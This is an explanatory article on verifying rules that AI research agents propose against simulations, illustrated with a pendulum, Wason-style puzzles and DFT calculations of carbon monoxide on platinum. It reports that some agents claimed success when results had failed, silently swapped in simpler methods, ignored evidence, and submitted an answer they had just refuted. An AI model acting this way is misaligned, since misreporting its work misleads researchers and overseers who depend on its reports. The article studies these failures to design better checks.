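# Checking mechanisms proposed by AI research agents against simulation, and avoiding coincidental fits

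## What is checked, and how a wrong rule can fit

An AI research agent is a language model that plans an investigation, runs code or experiments, reads the results and reports findings with little human direction. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) trace software that does part of a scientist's work to DENDRAL, a 1965 program that inferred molecular structures from mass spectra. DENDRAL generated candidate structures and eliminated those that the spectrum contradicted, and a chemist could inspect every step. Today's agents work on a far wider range of problems, but their reasoning is much harder to inspect.

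AI research agents now propose rules and causal explanations for physical, chemical and biological systems, often after seeing only a handful of cases. Where a trusted simulation of the system exists, the obvious way to check a proposal is to run the simulation and compare the results. But a wrong proposal may also agree with the simulation, especially on the cases the agent used to form it.

### One run of an agent

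*Agentic Exploration of Physics Models* (Nägele and Marquardt, 2025) describes an agent, SciExplorer, that receives a general question (what are the equations of motion of this system?), a tool that runs the hidden system from any starting conditions the agent picks, and the freedom to write its own analysis code. In one run, the agent launched a particle from several starting points, plotted the paths and guessed that something was attracting the particle. It located the centre of attraction with a numerical fit, then fitted the strength of a gravity-like force using a regression that keeps only the few terms needed to fit the data. It also checked whether energy and angular momentum behaved as the proposed law implied, then saved the law as a short program that gives the particle's acceleration.

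The agent proposes, simulates, fits and reports, and it may repeat the first three steps many times before reporting. A run took between a few minutes and more than an hour and a half. Most of that time was spent waiting for the language model, since the simulations ran quickly.

### Rule, prediction and mechanism

The claims in a report may differ in strength. A rule is a stated pattern that predicts an outcome from conditions, with or without a reason why the pattern holds. A prediction is what the rule implies for one case. A mechanism is a claim about what causes the outcome, and so about what would happen if the cause were changed.

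A pendulum shows the difference between a rule and a mechanism. One rule is that a pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing out and back, does not depend on the size of the swing. By this rule, a one-metre pendulum that takes 2.0 seconds when released at 5 degrees from the vertical will also take 2.0 seconds when released at 12 degrees. A possible mechanism is that the pull back towards the middle grows in proportion to the displacement, so a wider swing covers its longer path at a proportionally higher speed. This implies more than the rule does. The period should also stay constant for a weight on a spring if the spring's pull grows in the same way, and it should change wherever the pull stops growing in proportion to the displacement.

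Good predictions do not guarantee a good explanation, because a flexible formula can fit the data closely while bearing little resemblance to the law that produced them. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) put eleven language models into simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. At the end of a session, each model had to submit a program that predicts how particles move and a short explanation in words. The researchers scored the program by its error on particles the agent had not seen and the explanation against a rubric written by people. An attempt passed only if it did well on both. The strongest models passed about half of the worlds, and the model with the smallest prediction error did not have the best explanations.

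### Two kinds of ground truth

Any such score needs a ground truth, the answer the claim is compared with. There are two kinds, and they support different conclusions.

When testers construct a world, they know its hidden law exactly because they wrote it, and an agent cannot pass by reciting a textbook because the world is invented. Wiemann and colleagues built 22 such worlds, including some with forces that fade unusually fast or particles that the agent cannot see. In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*, Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) used a simulated chemical reactor with invented chemicals and a parlour game about an alien market whose traders refuse to sell certain things.

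A first-principles simulation computes what happens from basic physical laws, without anyone having fitted it to the pattern under study. The ground truth is then only approximate, because the subject is nature and the simulation leaves things out. For the pendulum, such a simulation solves the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where θ is the angle from the vertical, g the acceleration of gravity and L the length. The equation contains no air and no stretching cord. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, found that earlier measurements at swings above 35 degrees depart systematically from the frictionless answer, and they attribute the gap to air damping. In their own experiment they hung a slim lead cylinder on cotton thread, because nylon stretched too much.

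A rule that disagrees with a constructed world is wrong about that world, but when a rule disagrees with a first-principles simulation, the fault may lie in the simulation. Success in a constructed world, however, is evidence about the agent's ability, not direct evidence about any real chemical or particle. Testing a particular claim about nature usually requires a first-principles simulation or new measurements. Nägele and Marquardt point out that one can compare a theory with new experimental data without knowing the true law.

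### A rule that passes three tests and fails the fourth

Suppose an agent releases a simulated pendulum at 5, 10 and 15 degrees and reports that the period does not depend on the size of the swing. Suppose also that the check accepts agreement to within 1%. A person with a stopwatch could achieve roughly that precision, because Lima and Arun put human reaction time at about 0.2 seconds, and ten swings of a one-metre pendulum last about 20 seconds.

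The true period does depend on how far the pendulum swings. For modest angles it is close to T₀(1 + θ₀²/16), where T₀ is the period of very small swings and θ₀ is the release angle in radians. A release angle of 15 degrees (0.262 radians) lengthens the period by about 0.4%. Large angles require the exact formula, an integral that is easy to evaluate by computer. The table gives exact values for a one-metre pendulum.

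| Release angle | Increase over the smallest swings | Time for ten swings | Rule at a 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.05% | 20.07 s | passes |
| 10° | 0.19% | 20.10 s | passes |
| 15° | 0.43% | 20.15 s | passes |
| 30° | 1.7% | 20.41 s | fails |
| 90° | 18% | 23.68 s | fails |

The rule fails at large angles because the pull towards the middle is proportional to sin θ. For small angles, sin θ and θ are almost equal, so the pull grows nearly in proportion to the displacement. At 90 degrees, the pull is about 36% weaker than proportional growth would make it, so the pendulum comes back later than the rule predicts.

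A regime is a range of conditions in which the same effects dominate. A pendulum's small swings are one regime and its wide swings another, with no sharp border between them. Galileo's observation that the period stays constant was accurate for small swings. Early pendulum clocks swung through arcs of about 100 degrees and kept poorer time as a result, so clockmakers later cut the arc to a few degrees, where Galileo's rule holds. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) reports the same problem in particle physics, where agents used a way of telling two particles apart that worked at one distance from a simulated detector and failed at another.

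The releases at 5, 10 and 15 degrees are the suggesting cases, which the agent had seen when it formed or adjusted its rule. Their agreement with the rule is almost no evidence for it, since the agent chose the rule to agree with them. Fresh cases are those that played no part in forming, adjusting or selecting the rule. Nägele and Marquardt, for example, suggest running several explorations and keeping whichever model best matches new data. This is a sensible way to find a good model, but the new data are no longer fresh for that model because they were used to select it.

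A fresh test is also not enough. A release at 12 degrees would be fresh, but the wrong rule would still pass. Such agreement between a wrong rule and the data is called a coincidental fit.

### Luck, and cases on which the rules agree

A coincidental fit can come about in two ways, and the remedies differ.

An agent that tries enough rules on the same few cases will find a wrong one that fits by accident. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured this effect on data from randomized experiments in which, by design, the treatment did nothing. Eleven language models each had ten rounds to revise their analysis after seeing the estimated effect. A valid 95% interval should wrongly exclude zero 5% of the time. The reported intervals did so in 11.1% of experiments, against 7.5% for each model's first analysis, chosen before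 it had seen any result. The search therefore added 3.6 percentage points, and the other 2.5 points of excess were already present in the first analyses. The study tested statistical analyses, but the problem applies directly to physical laws, and it can be far worse when an agent tries hundreds of candidate rules on a handful of cases.

The other source is a set of cases on which the right rule and the wrong one give the same answer. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated room with altered physics, in which a red ball and a blue ball change colours when they collide. The balls might exchange colours, or each might flip independently, from red to blue or from blue to red. Both rules predict the same result for every collision between red and blue, so repeating that collision cannot distinguish them. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra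 tested the rules by colliding two red balls, which would both stay red under exchange but both turn blue under flipping. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

Testing more cases of the same kind will usually expose a rule that matched by luck, because it has no reason to keep matching and tends to fail within a few fresh cases. More cases would help little with the pendulum, since the small-swing formula would pass a hundred more releases between 5 and 15 degrees if each were judged to 1%. A more accurate clock would help there, because the formula's error exceeds 0.1% at any release above 7 degrees. Neither more cases of the same kind nor better measurement would help with the colour-changing balls. Exchange and flipping give the same result when a red ball hits a blue one, so separating them requires a different kind of case.

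Psychologists have known a version of this problem since 1960, when Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a hidden rule and let them test other triples. Many people guess something like "even numbers increasing by two" and try 8, 10, 12, which passes. The hidden rule was any three increasing numbers, so every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, and testing more of them cannot expose the mistake. Six of the 29 announced the right rule at their first attempt, according to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven language models on similar puzzles. The models also tended to propose triples that fitted their current guess. Among those that reason at length before answering, prompts to consider counterexamples or opposites raised the success rate from 42% to 56% on average. Most of these models are now old. *FALSIFYBENCH*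 (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tested some newer ones, using categories of words instead of numbers. The best of its twelve models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found 75% of the hidden rules.

The same error occurred in the alien market of Werbrouck and colleagues, where traders refuse anything with a p or an m in its name. Agents very often began by asking for an apple, and some came to believe they had validated the rule that the market rejects words with a double p. Every word with a double p is refused, but asking for a pear, which has only one p, would have exposed the mistake.

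Wason's subjects guessed rules that were too narrow, whereas the pendulum rule is too broad. Counterexamples to a rule that is too narrow lie outside its scope, where it wrongly implies a different outcome. If the rule is too broad, they lie within its scope, usually far from the cases that suggested it.

### Why agents make an old problem sharper

Human scientists make all of these mistakes too. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that human time used to limit how many analyses anyone could try, and that agents have reduced the effort of trying one to almost nothing. They gave two agents the same American health survey, asked one to find that vitamin D goes with less depression and the other to find no correlation, and allowed only defensible choices of method. Both agents produced the result they were asked for. Because they were told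 what to conclude, the exercise shows how much defensible choices can change the result, but not what an agent would do unprompted. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because on a common scale the first agent's estimate lies inside the second agent's wide interval. Even so, one would be reported as an association and the other as no association.

The second change is that an agent can write a fluent explanation for whichever rule survives. The room of Yang and colleagues included a control scene with ordinary physics. Even there, an automated judge rejected 13 of 36 reports for claiming altered laws that did not exist or for giving explanations the evidence did not support, though none of the 13 came from GPT-6-Astra or Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, decided that a grey floor tile had lower friction because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball had already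 been moving before each push.

One also can't count on the agent to notice that a rule is wrong. Ríos-García and colleagues examined more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains and found that agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the records and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. The percentages are a poor guide to current systems, because newer models have overtaken the ones tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) and a language model did the labelling, but they are reason enough to put the check outside the agent.

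A reviewer can judge a claim in six steps. The first is to turn it into a prediction that could fail, with a stated tolerance. The second is to find out whether the simulation is accurate enough in the relevant regime to test that prediction. The third is to estimate how easily a wrong rule could have fitted by chance, given how many rules the agent tried. The fourth is to keep the test cases out of reach of the agent's search and to include some on which rival rules disagree. The fifth is to test the claimed cause separately from the prediction. The last is to decide what can be said about the claim, considering how often agents' mechanisms have proved right before. The tolerance has to be set first because most of the later steps depend on it. For example, the pendulum rule passes at a release angle of 15 degrees if the tolerance is 1%, but fails if it is 0.1%.

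## Turning an agent's claim into a prediction that can fail

A report from an AI research agent is usually several pages of prose, plots and code, and the claim worth checking may be spread across all of them. Before setting a tolerance, a reviewer has to find the rule, the cause the agent gives for it, and the range of conditions over which the agent thinks it holds.

In the pendulum example, the rule is that the period is constant, and the cause is a pull that grows in proportion to the displacement. The agent gave no range. It released the pendulum from at most 15 degrees but worded its conclusion as if it applied to every swing.

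The prose of a report is also an unreliable guide to what the agent ran. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude attempt four machine-learning papers with little human help. One plan called for a new way of searching through possible futures inside a learned model of the world. When training stalled after 1% of its steps, the coding agent switched to a simpler standard method. Three of the four attempts failed, and the agents tended to report success even when the results had plainly failed. Trehan and Chopra attribute this to a reliance on summary files instead of raw logs. Four attempts with models from 2025 can't show how common the problem is, but a reviewer can easily guard against it by taking the rule from the code and the cases from the logs, and relying on the prose only for the cause, which is seldom written down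 anywhere else.

### A vague claim made testable

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, asked an agent running on GPT-5.5 which crystal structure has the lowest energy under a particular machine-learned potential for each compound in a family, and why. A machine-learned potential is a model trained to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. One family was the double perovskites, oxides in which two different metals share one kind of site. The two metals may alternate in all three directions, as sodium and chlorine do in rock salt, or form layers or columns.

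At one point the agent proposed that a difference in size or covalency (how much a metal shares electrons with the oxygen around it) can still produce rock-salt order when the metals have equal charges. Almost nothing could refute the claim as worded. One favourable example is enough to satisfy "can", the claim doesn't specify how large the difference must be, and if one cause failed to produce the order, the failure could always be attributed to the absence of the other.

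A testable version of the claim is limited to one cause and makes a comparison instead of saying what "can" happen. In the table below, the energy advantage is how much lower in energy rock-salt order is than the next best ordering. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the claim | Entry written before the run |
|---|---|
| Rule | At equal charge, rock-salt order has a larger energy advantage when the metals differ more in size |
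| Cause | The difference in size |
| Range | Double perovskites whose two metals have equal charge and similar covalency |
| Prediction | Ten pairs with radii more than 0.15 ångström apart have an average advantage at least 10 meV per atom larger than ten pairs less than 0.05 ångström apart |
| Rival | Only a difference in charge matters, so the two averages lie within 5 meV of each other |
| Undecided | The first average is larger by between 5 and 10 meV |

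If the average advantage were more than 5 meV smaller for the pairs that differ more in size, that would count against both explanations. A second entry could treat covalency the same way.

The agent's final rule for this family is harder to turn into a prediction that can fail. In Takahara and Mizoguchi's one-line summary, charge contrast is the primary rule, size and covalency refine it, and certain other metals in the crystal create exceptions. If a compound with a strong charge contrast turned out to have layered order, one could attribute that to size, covalency or an exception. As a practical criterion, a rule should be specific enough for someone to write a short program that takes a composition and returns an ordering. Nobody could write that program from this summary, because it doesn't specify how much charge contrast is enough or which factor takes precedence when charge and size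 favour different orderings. The full hypothesis is longer and may settle some of this. If it doesn't, the reviewer should send the claim back, because a reviewer who filled the gaps would be testing their own rule instead of the agent's.

### A sign or a number

The table contains a signed prediction, which is a prediction that one quantity exceeds another. Signed predictions suit simulations whose absolute values are doubtful, because an error that affects both quantities equally cancels in the comparison. But a guess gets the sign right about half the time. Requiring a minimum difference, or several comparisons, makes the test harder to pass by luck.

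A number with a tolerance is usually stricter. The pendulum rule implies that ten swings of a one-metre pendulum take 20.06 seconds at any release angle, and a reviewer might allow 1% either way. But the tolerance has to suit the rival as well. If two rules predict the values p₁ and p₂, and each may be wrong by up to t, then some results will pass both rules unless

|p₁ − p₂| > 2t.

At 30 degrees the exact formula gives 20.41 seconds, so with a tolerance of ±1%, a measurement of 20.23 seconds would pass both rules. At 90 degrees the two accepted ranges are more than three seconds apart.

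An arbitrary threshold can by itself decide whether a prediction passes or fails. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to propose small experiments following up on seven papers about language processing. For each experiment, the agent had to state in advance a threshold the result should pass. Separate agents then ran the experiments, and three models, two of them from the same six, reviewed the evidence. Four of the proposals, all prompted by the same paper, tested whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. The reviewers read all four results as support, but only the three proposals that had set the threshold at 5 percentage points passed. The fourth had set it at 8 and failed.

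Across all 415 experiments, the reviewers found the evidence inconclusive in 20% of the sound experiments that passed their thresholds. They also judged that half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds were informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis. The reviewers were language models, and there is no human baseline for their judgements, but the results show why the entry needs a reason for its tolerance as well as a figure. Good reasons that are available before the run include the known error of the simulation, the gap between the rival predictions, and the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

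### Naming a rival

One way to find rival rules is to ask what else the cases that suggested the claim have in common. Jhaveri and colleagues built their number puzzles so that several rules fitted the opening example. The triple 79, 43, 31 consists entirely of primes, never increases, is all positive and contains at least one prime. Reversing it to 31, 43, 79 breaks only the rule about order, and changing 79 to 80 breaks only the rule that every number is prime. Similarly, the three pendulum releases all had small angles, which suggests the rival rule that the period is constant only for small swings.

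Earlier machines had this step built in. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam represented its competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

Agents built on language models do much less of this unprompted. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, on invented networks of 20 genes, each with one hidden fault. The models could experiment on a network before naming the fault. Because the researchers knew each network, they could work out which experiments would separate the true fault from others that produced the same initial symptoms. Such experiments made up 24.1% of the models' choices,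 compared with the 19.2% expected from random choice.

The researchers then gave the models complete records of earlier investigations and two candidate faults to choose between. When the record also listed what each fault predicted for every experiment, the models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. Without those predictions, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The models could interpret a decisive result, but they often failed to work out what each fault predicted.

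A reviewer should therefore write down what the rival explanation predicts as well as its name. If both explanations are precise enough, a short program can calculate their predictions, so no one has to derive them by reasoning.

The "undecided" band in the table matters too. In another test, Gogleva and colleagues used results where the values predicted for the two faults differed by less than the measurement noise. The models identified these results as uninformative only 30% to 53% of the time. They usually picked whichever prediction was closer to the result.

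### When part of the claim is missing

Some reports give a rule without a cause. That is acceptable, and the reviewer can test the rule's predictions as usual, but a successful test supports only the rule. If the reviewer later asks for a cause, the agent will probably supply a fluent one. That cause is a new claim that needs its own entry and fresh test cases, since the agent formed it after seeing the results.

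Other reports name a cause that the agent's runs never isolated. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) gives an example from XCIENTIST, a system that tests research ideas and writes them up. XCIENTIST had matched results comparing a complete question-answering method with a baseline, but not for every component of the method. It therefore limited its conclusion to the performance and efficiency of the whole method, without crediting individual components. A reviewer can narrow a claim in the same way before testing it, by keeping the rule and listing the cause as untested.

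When an agent names a cause without saying where it holds, the reviewer should ask for a limit before any further run. If the agent gives none, it is better to record a narrow claim and a wide claim, each with its own verdict. The narrow claim covers only the cases that suggested the cause. For the pendulum rule, these are swings of 5 to 15 degrees, where the rule is correct to within 1%. But a cause usually implies more than that. A pull that grows in proportion to the displacement would keep the period constant at every angle, so an agent that names this cause without a limit is also making a claim about wide swings. The range also matters for the later regime-shift check, which tests the stated mechanism at a setting the agent did not use to justify it.

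### Fixing the entry before the run

Researchers in psychology and medicine often register their predictions before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adapts the practice to studies in which AI agents are the participants. Its template requires researchers to fix the model version and settings, commit to the exact prompts, disclose pilot tests, and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones.

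Most of this carries over to checking an agent's claim against a simulation. The entry should contain the simulation's version and settings, the cases, the predictions of the claim and its rival, the tolerance and the reason for it, and the verdict for each possible outcome. It should also list any runs the agent or the reviewer has already made. The file should be kept where the agent cannot edit it.

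The entry also needs a condition for a valid run. For a pendulum, the condition might be that the simulation reproduces the known period of very small swings. Without such a condition, it is tempting to look for faults in the simulation only when the result is unwelcome. In one attempt that Trehan and Chopra describe, the agents went on to test a hypothesis even though their baseline performed 95% below published benchmarks, which made any comparison meaningless.

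Good ideas often come from unexpected results, and fixed predictions still leave room to pursue them because simulations are usually easy to repeat. An agent that learns something from a failed prediction can revise its rule, and the reviewer can register the new version and test it on fresh cases. But the same ease lets someone run the simulation first and write the "prediction" afterwards. A reviewer can catch the simplest version of this by comparing the date of the entry with the simulation's logs.

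### Why the agent should not do this alone

Ríos-García and colleagues studied how agents handle their own hypotheses in tasks including simulating molecules, identifying dissolved metals and inferring hidden circuits. Their percentages on reasoning come from a sample of 626 traces, out of more than 25,000 runs. A trace is the step-by-step record of what an agent wrote and did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on, then linked the steps that depended on one another. A hypothesis with no link to a test counted as an untested claim, and a result that led to no other step counted as ignored evidence.

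| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| At least one untested claim | 53% |
| At least one piece of ignored evidence | 68% |
| A belief revised after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% figure is the share of traces in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of all evidence that agents ignored. Longer investigations also give an agent more chances to leave a result unused. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and used the most tools, ignored some evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also revised its beliefs after a refutation more often, in 41% of traces compared with 13%.

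One of the models under test also did the labelling. Three experts reviewed its labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the results. The age of the models is a bigger limitation.

In one of the traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made an error that a written prediction could have prevented. It was trying to identify a compound from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, in which hydrogen atoms in different surroundings give separate signals. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum. One simulated signal came from six hydrogens, but the measured signal came from three, and the agent concluded, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, reasoning that simulations are approximate. The positions of simulated signals are approximate, but the number of hydrogens follows from the proposed structure.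 If the agent had written down beforehand that the simulation must show a three-hydrogen signal, it would have had no grounds to dismiss the mismatch as simulation error.

In Kanke, the agents were no better at predicting whether their own experiments would pass than a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the original paper and the written proposals. This suggests that another forecaster can make the prediction with little loss of accuracy.

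An agent could reasonably draft the rival explanations and write the programs that calculate their predictions. Fa and Culjak argue that an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can try to refute it just as easily, and that no result is complete without the best such attempt. The reviewer should still choose the tolerance, lock the entry and leave the comparison to a program.

### A protocol for recording hypotheses

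In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, Kevin Jablonka, who worked on the study of reasoning traces, argues that one usually can't trust a scientific result without trusting the process behind it. Takahara and Mizoguchi built the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol for their crystal agent to try to make that process visible.

Under the protocol, the agent registers each hypothesis with an observable prediction and a probability that the hypothesis is true. The probability can change only when the agent attaches evidence, and if the evidence is a calculation, the agent must also certify that the method and result are sound. The agent may declare a hypothesis supported once the probability reaches 0.8 and refuted once it falls to 0.2. It can also shelve a hypothesis that it cannot test further. The software logs every change and never overwrites an earlier entry.

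The log lets readers follow a claim through a run. The claim about size and covalency in double perovskites rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests. A textbook explanation based on the metals' electronic structure fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and a revised version fell from 0.58 to 0.18.

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the protocol with an ordinary planning agent that had the same model, question and computational tools, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent using the protocol updated its beliefs in the step right after recording evidence 78% of the time.

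The design partly guaranteed this difference. The protocol's tools recorded changes of belief automatically, whereas the planning agent could record a change only by describing it in prose. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5.5 will keep an orderly record when given tools for it. It did not measure whether the protocol made the agent's conclusions more accurate.

Weaker models used the protocol less well. In one of three runs, GPT-4.1 registered three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses. This fits an earlier finding by Ríos-García and colleagues, who attributed 41.4% of the explained variation in success to the model's reasoning ability and only 1.5% to the software around it. However, they compared only two simple designs for that software.

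Even a complete record can't guarantee that the tests were severe, because the agent chose the probabilities itself and certified its own evidence. None of the hypotheses that started above 0.7 ended below 0.5. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have tested its favourites too gently, and suggest that programs or an independent agent could check the evidence in future versions. An unaltered log also doesn't prove that a prediction came first, because an agent could run a calculation and then register a hypothesis that matches the result. For now, the record may be most useful for listing the rejected hypotheses as well as the surviving one, since a reviewer needs that list to count how many rules the agent tried.

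## Deciding whether a simulation can serve as ground truth

For a pendulum, an exact formula gives the period at any release angle. Most systems have no such formula, so a reviewer has to rely on a simulation with errors of its own. Verification checks that the simulation solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that those equations are right for the question. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that both assume the input file states the equations its author intended. When an agent wrote the file, the reviewer has to check this assumption too.

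### Four checks, in order

Suppose an agent simulates the one-metre pendulum with the leapfrog method, a common way of advancing motion in small time steps, and chooses a step of 0.1 seconds. For small swings, this method makes the period too short by a fraction of about

(ωh)²/24,

where h is the step and ω = √(g/L), with g and L as before. Here the error is 0.41%. Releasing the pendulum at 15 degrees lengthens the true period by 0.43%, so the two almost cancel. The simulation gives 20.065 seconds for ten swings, and the wrong rule, that the period never changes, predicts 20.061. The rule would pass even at a tolerance of 0.1%.

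The first check is whether the simulation can reproduce a known answer. Ten very small swings should take 20.06 seconds, but this simulation gives 19.98, which reveals the fault. For harder problems, *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of known answer: systems small enough to solve exactly, results that follow from a symmetry, and special cases with a formula. People still have to write these tests for each task.

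Next, the reviewer refines the step size or grid until the result settles. Halving the pendulum's step three times gives 20.127, 20.142 and 20.146 seconds. Each change is about a quarter of the one before, as expected for this method, so the remaining error is roughly a third of the last change, or 0.001 seconds. With the refined result, the wrong rule fails at the 0.1% tolerance.

The third check is to compare the simulation with a second code or a second method. A second code that solves the same equations can reveal a programming mistake, but finding out that the equations are wrong takes a method with different approximations.

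Finally, the reviewer states the simulation's error and compares it with the effect claimed. If the effect is a difference Δ between two cases and the simulation may be wrong about that difference by up to e, then even the sign is uncertain unless

e < |Δ|.

The error that matters is the one in the difference between the two simulated results. The coarse pendulum simulation underestimates the period at 5 and 15 degrees by almost the same amount, so comparing the two would still have shown that the period changes. But e must also include the error from whatever the equations leave out, which can't be measured by refining the time step.

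### Carbon monoxide on platinum

Density functional theory (DFT) is the most widely used first-principles method for materials. Solving the exact quantum equations for many interacting electrons takes far too much computation, so DFT works with the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point. The theory would be exact if anyone knew the formula for one term, the exchange-correlation functional, which accounts for the subtler effects of electrons on one another. No one does, so researchers have to approximate it. The simplest approximation uses only the density at each point. Generalized gradient approximations (GGAs) also use how steeply the density changes, and the most common is PBE.

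These approximations fail at the seemingly easy task of predicting where a carbon monoxide molecule sticks to the flat platinum surface known as Pt(111). Low-temperature experiments find it on top of a single atom. In *CO on Pt(111) puzzle; A possible solution*, Grinberg, Yourdshahyan and Rappe confirmed a 2001 finding by Feibelman and colleagues that DFT instead puts it in the hollow between three atoms. They traced the error to GGAs describing single, double and triple bonds with unequal accuracy, which matters when a molecule exchanges one kind of bond for another.

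The calculations had passed the usual checks. *CO adsorption on the Pt(111) surface* reports that well-converged calculations favoured the hollow with both kinds of approximation and with various codes. Only methods that treat the electrons differently gave another answer. In *Self-consistent convolutional density functional approximations* (2023), a quantum Monte Carlo calculation, which samples the electrons' positions at random, clearly placed the molecule on top. *CO adsorption on Pt(111) studied by periodic coupled cluster theory* reports that the random phase approximation, a more computationally demanding treatment of how electrons move together, also resolves the puzzle satisfactorily.

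A remedy that takes less computation is to mix in some exactly computed exchange, which is one part of the uncertain term. *Practical and accurate density functionals for transition-metal heterogeneous catalysis* (2026) found that, in one such mixture, a share of about 15% moved the molecule to the top site. But *Correlating Optical and Structural Properties of CO on Transition Metal Surfaces* notes that two popular mixtures still get platinum wrong, and that people can adjust the share to match an experiment. If someone tunes a simulation until it reproduces a measurement, that measurement can no longer validate the simulation.

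A simulation can also be valid for one question and not for another. *Vibrational Recognition of Adsorption Sites for Carbon Monoxide on Platinum* (2007) used DFT to calculate how fast the bond in carbon monoxide vibrates at each site. The calculated frequencies were within 2% of the measured ones, close enough to identify the site from a measurement. But the same calculations gave the wrong site the lowest energy.

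### What the DREAMS agents computed

In *DREAMS*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle to a team of agents that plans DFT calculations, runs them on a computing cluster and repairs failed jobs. The researchers have since rebuilt the system and revised the paper.

| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Claude Opus 4.8 checking its work |
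| Published value in the prompt | 0.24 eV, with a request to explain any disagreement and improve the accuracy | none |
| Energy advantage of the hollow site (PBE) | 0.104 eV | 0.108 eV |
| Same calculation by a human expert | 0.108 eV | 0.108 eV |

Carbon monoxide binds to this surface with a measured energy of about 1.3 electronvolts (eV), a unit suited to single molecules. An error of less than a tenth of that energy is enough to reverse the site preference.

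The first result is weaker evidence of the agents' skill because the prompt specified which site should win and by how much. The current version omits that hint, but the underlying model may still have learned the published answer in training.

The current version also shows how little a matching number can prove. Wang and colleagues ran it with and without a set of checks on every essential step. Without the checks, the agents came within 0.2% of the expert's value, but only 81% of the steps succeeded. The tests of how thick the platinum slab and the empty space above it should be had not converged, so the agents picked settings that seemed reasonable. Their answer was close partly because errors cancelled. With the checks, every step succeeded, but the models had to read about thirteen times as much text. The checks also flagged that the agents had not tested the energy cutoff, which controls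 how fine the calculation is. The agents then tested it and raised it from 80 to 95 rydbergs.

The current calculation is well verified, but it still disagrees with nature. Wang and colleagues conclude that theory at the GGA level can't resolve the discrepancy. They also ran an ensemble of slightly different functionals to estimate the uncertainty. The ensemble favored the hollow site by 0.12 eV with a standard deviation of 0.01 eV, so a tie was more than ten standard deviations away. That spread is a poor guide to the real error, because every functional in the ensemble was a GGA and could share the same flaw.

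The explanation also agrees with the calculation. Wang and colleagues found that the molecule takes 0.15 to 0.18 electrons more charge from the platinum in the hollow than on top, and took this as the reason it binds more strongly in the hollow. *Correlating Optical and Structural Properties of CO on Transition Metal Surfaces* reports that earlier theoretical studies attribute the wrong prediction to the same charge transfer. The University of Michigan's undated project page, *DREAMS*, nevertheless presents the analysis as confirming the "right answer for the right physical reason", and doesn't mention that experiments find the molecule on top.

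Suppose an agent proposed that carbon monoxide adsorbs wherever it can draw the most charge from platinum. The rule would agree with a converged PBE calculation, a second code and a human expert, but it would be wrong about the real surface. PBE gets the sign of the energy difference between adsorption sites wrong, so its error on this comparison must exceed the size of the effect, 0.108 eV. A reviewer who knew this could reject PBE as ground truth before running any calculations.

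### Faults in the agent's own runs

An agent can also get a wrong result from a sound method by setting up the simulation incorrectly. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Large Language Model Reasoning for Autonomous Functional Materials Discovery* (Rothfarb, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes MASTER, a system that turns a plain-language request into a DFT calculation. One request was for an osmium atom on a copper surface, with carbon monoxide attached. The first structure had two layers of copper instead of the six requested. The second had six layers, but the carbon monoxide was upside down, with its oxygen facing the osmium, and the third was correct.

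DFT software would usually accept either faulty structure and return an energy. MASTER caught both because one agent inspects the structure file and pictures of the structure from several angles, then fills in a form that experts designed around common mistakes. Another agent reads the form and decides whether to send the structure back for correction. Across 180 test runs, human experts judged 47.8% of the structures correct at the first attempt and 97.2% correct after up to two corrections.

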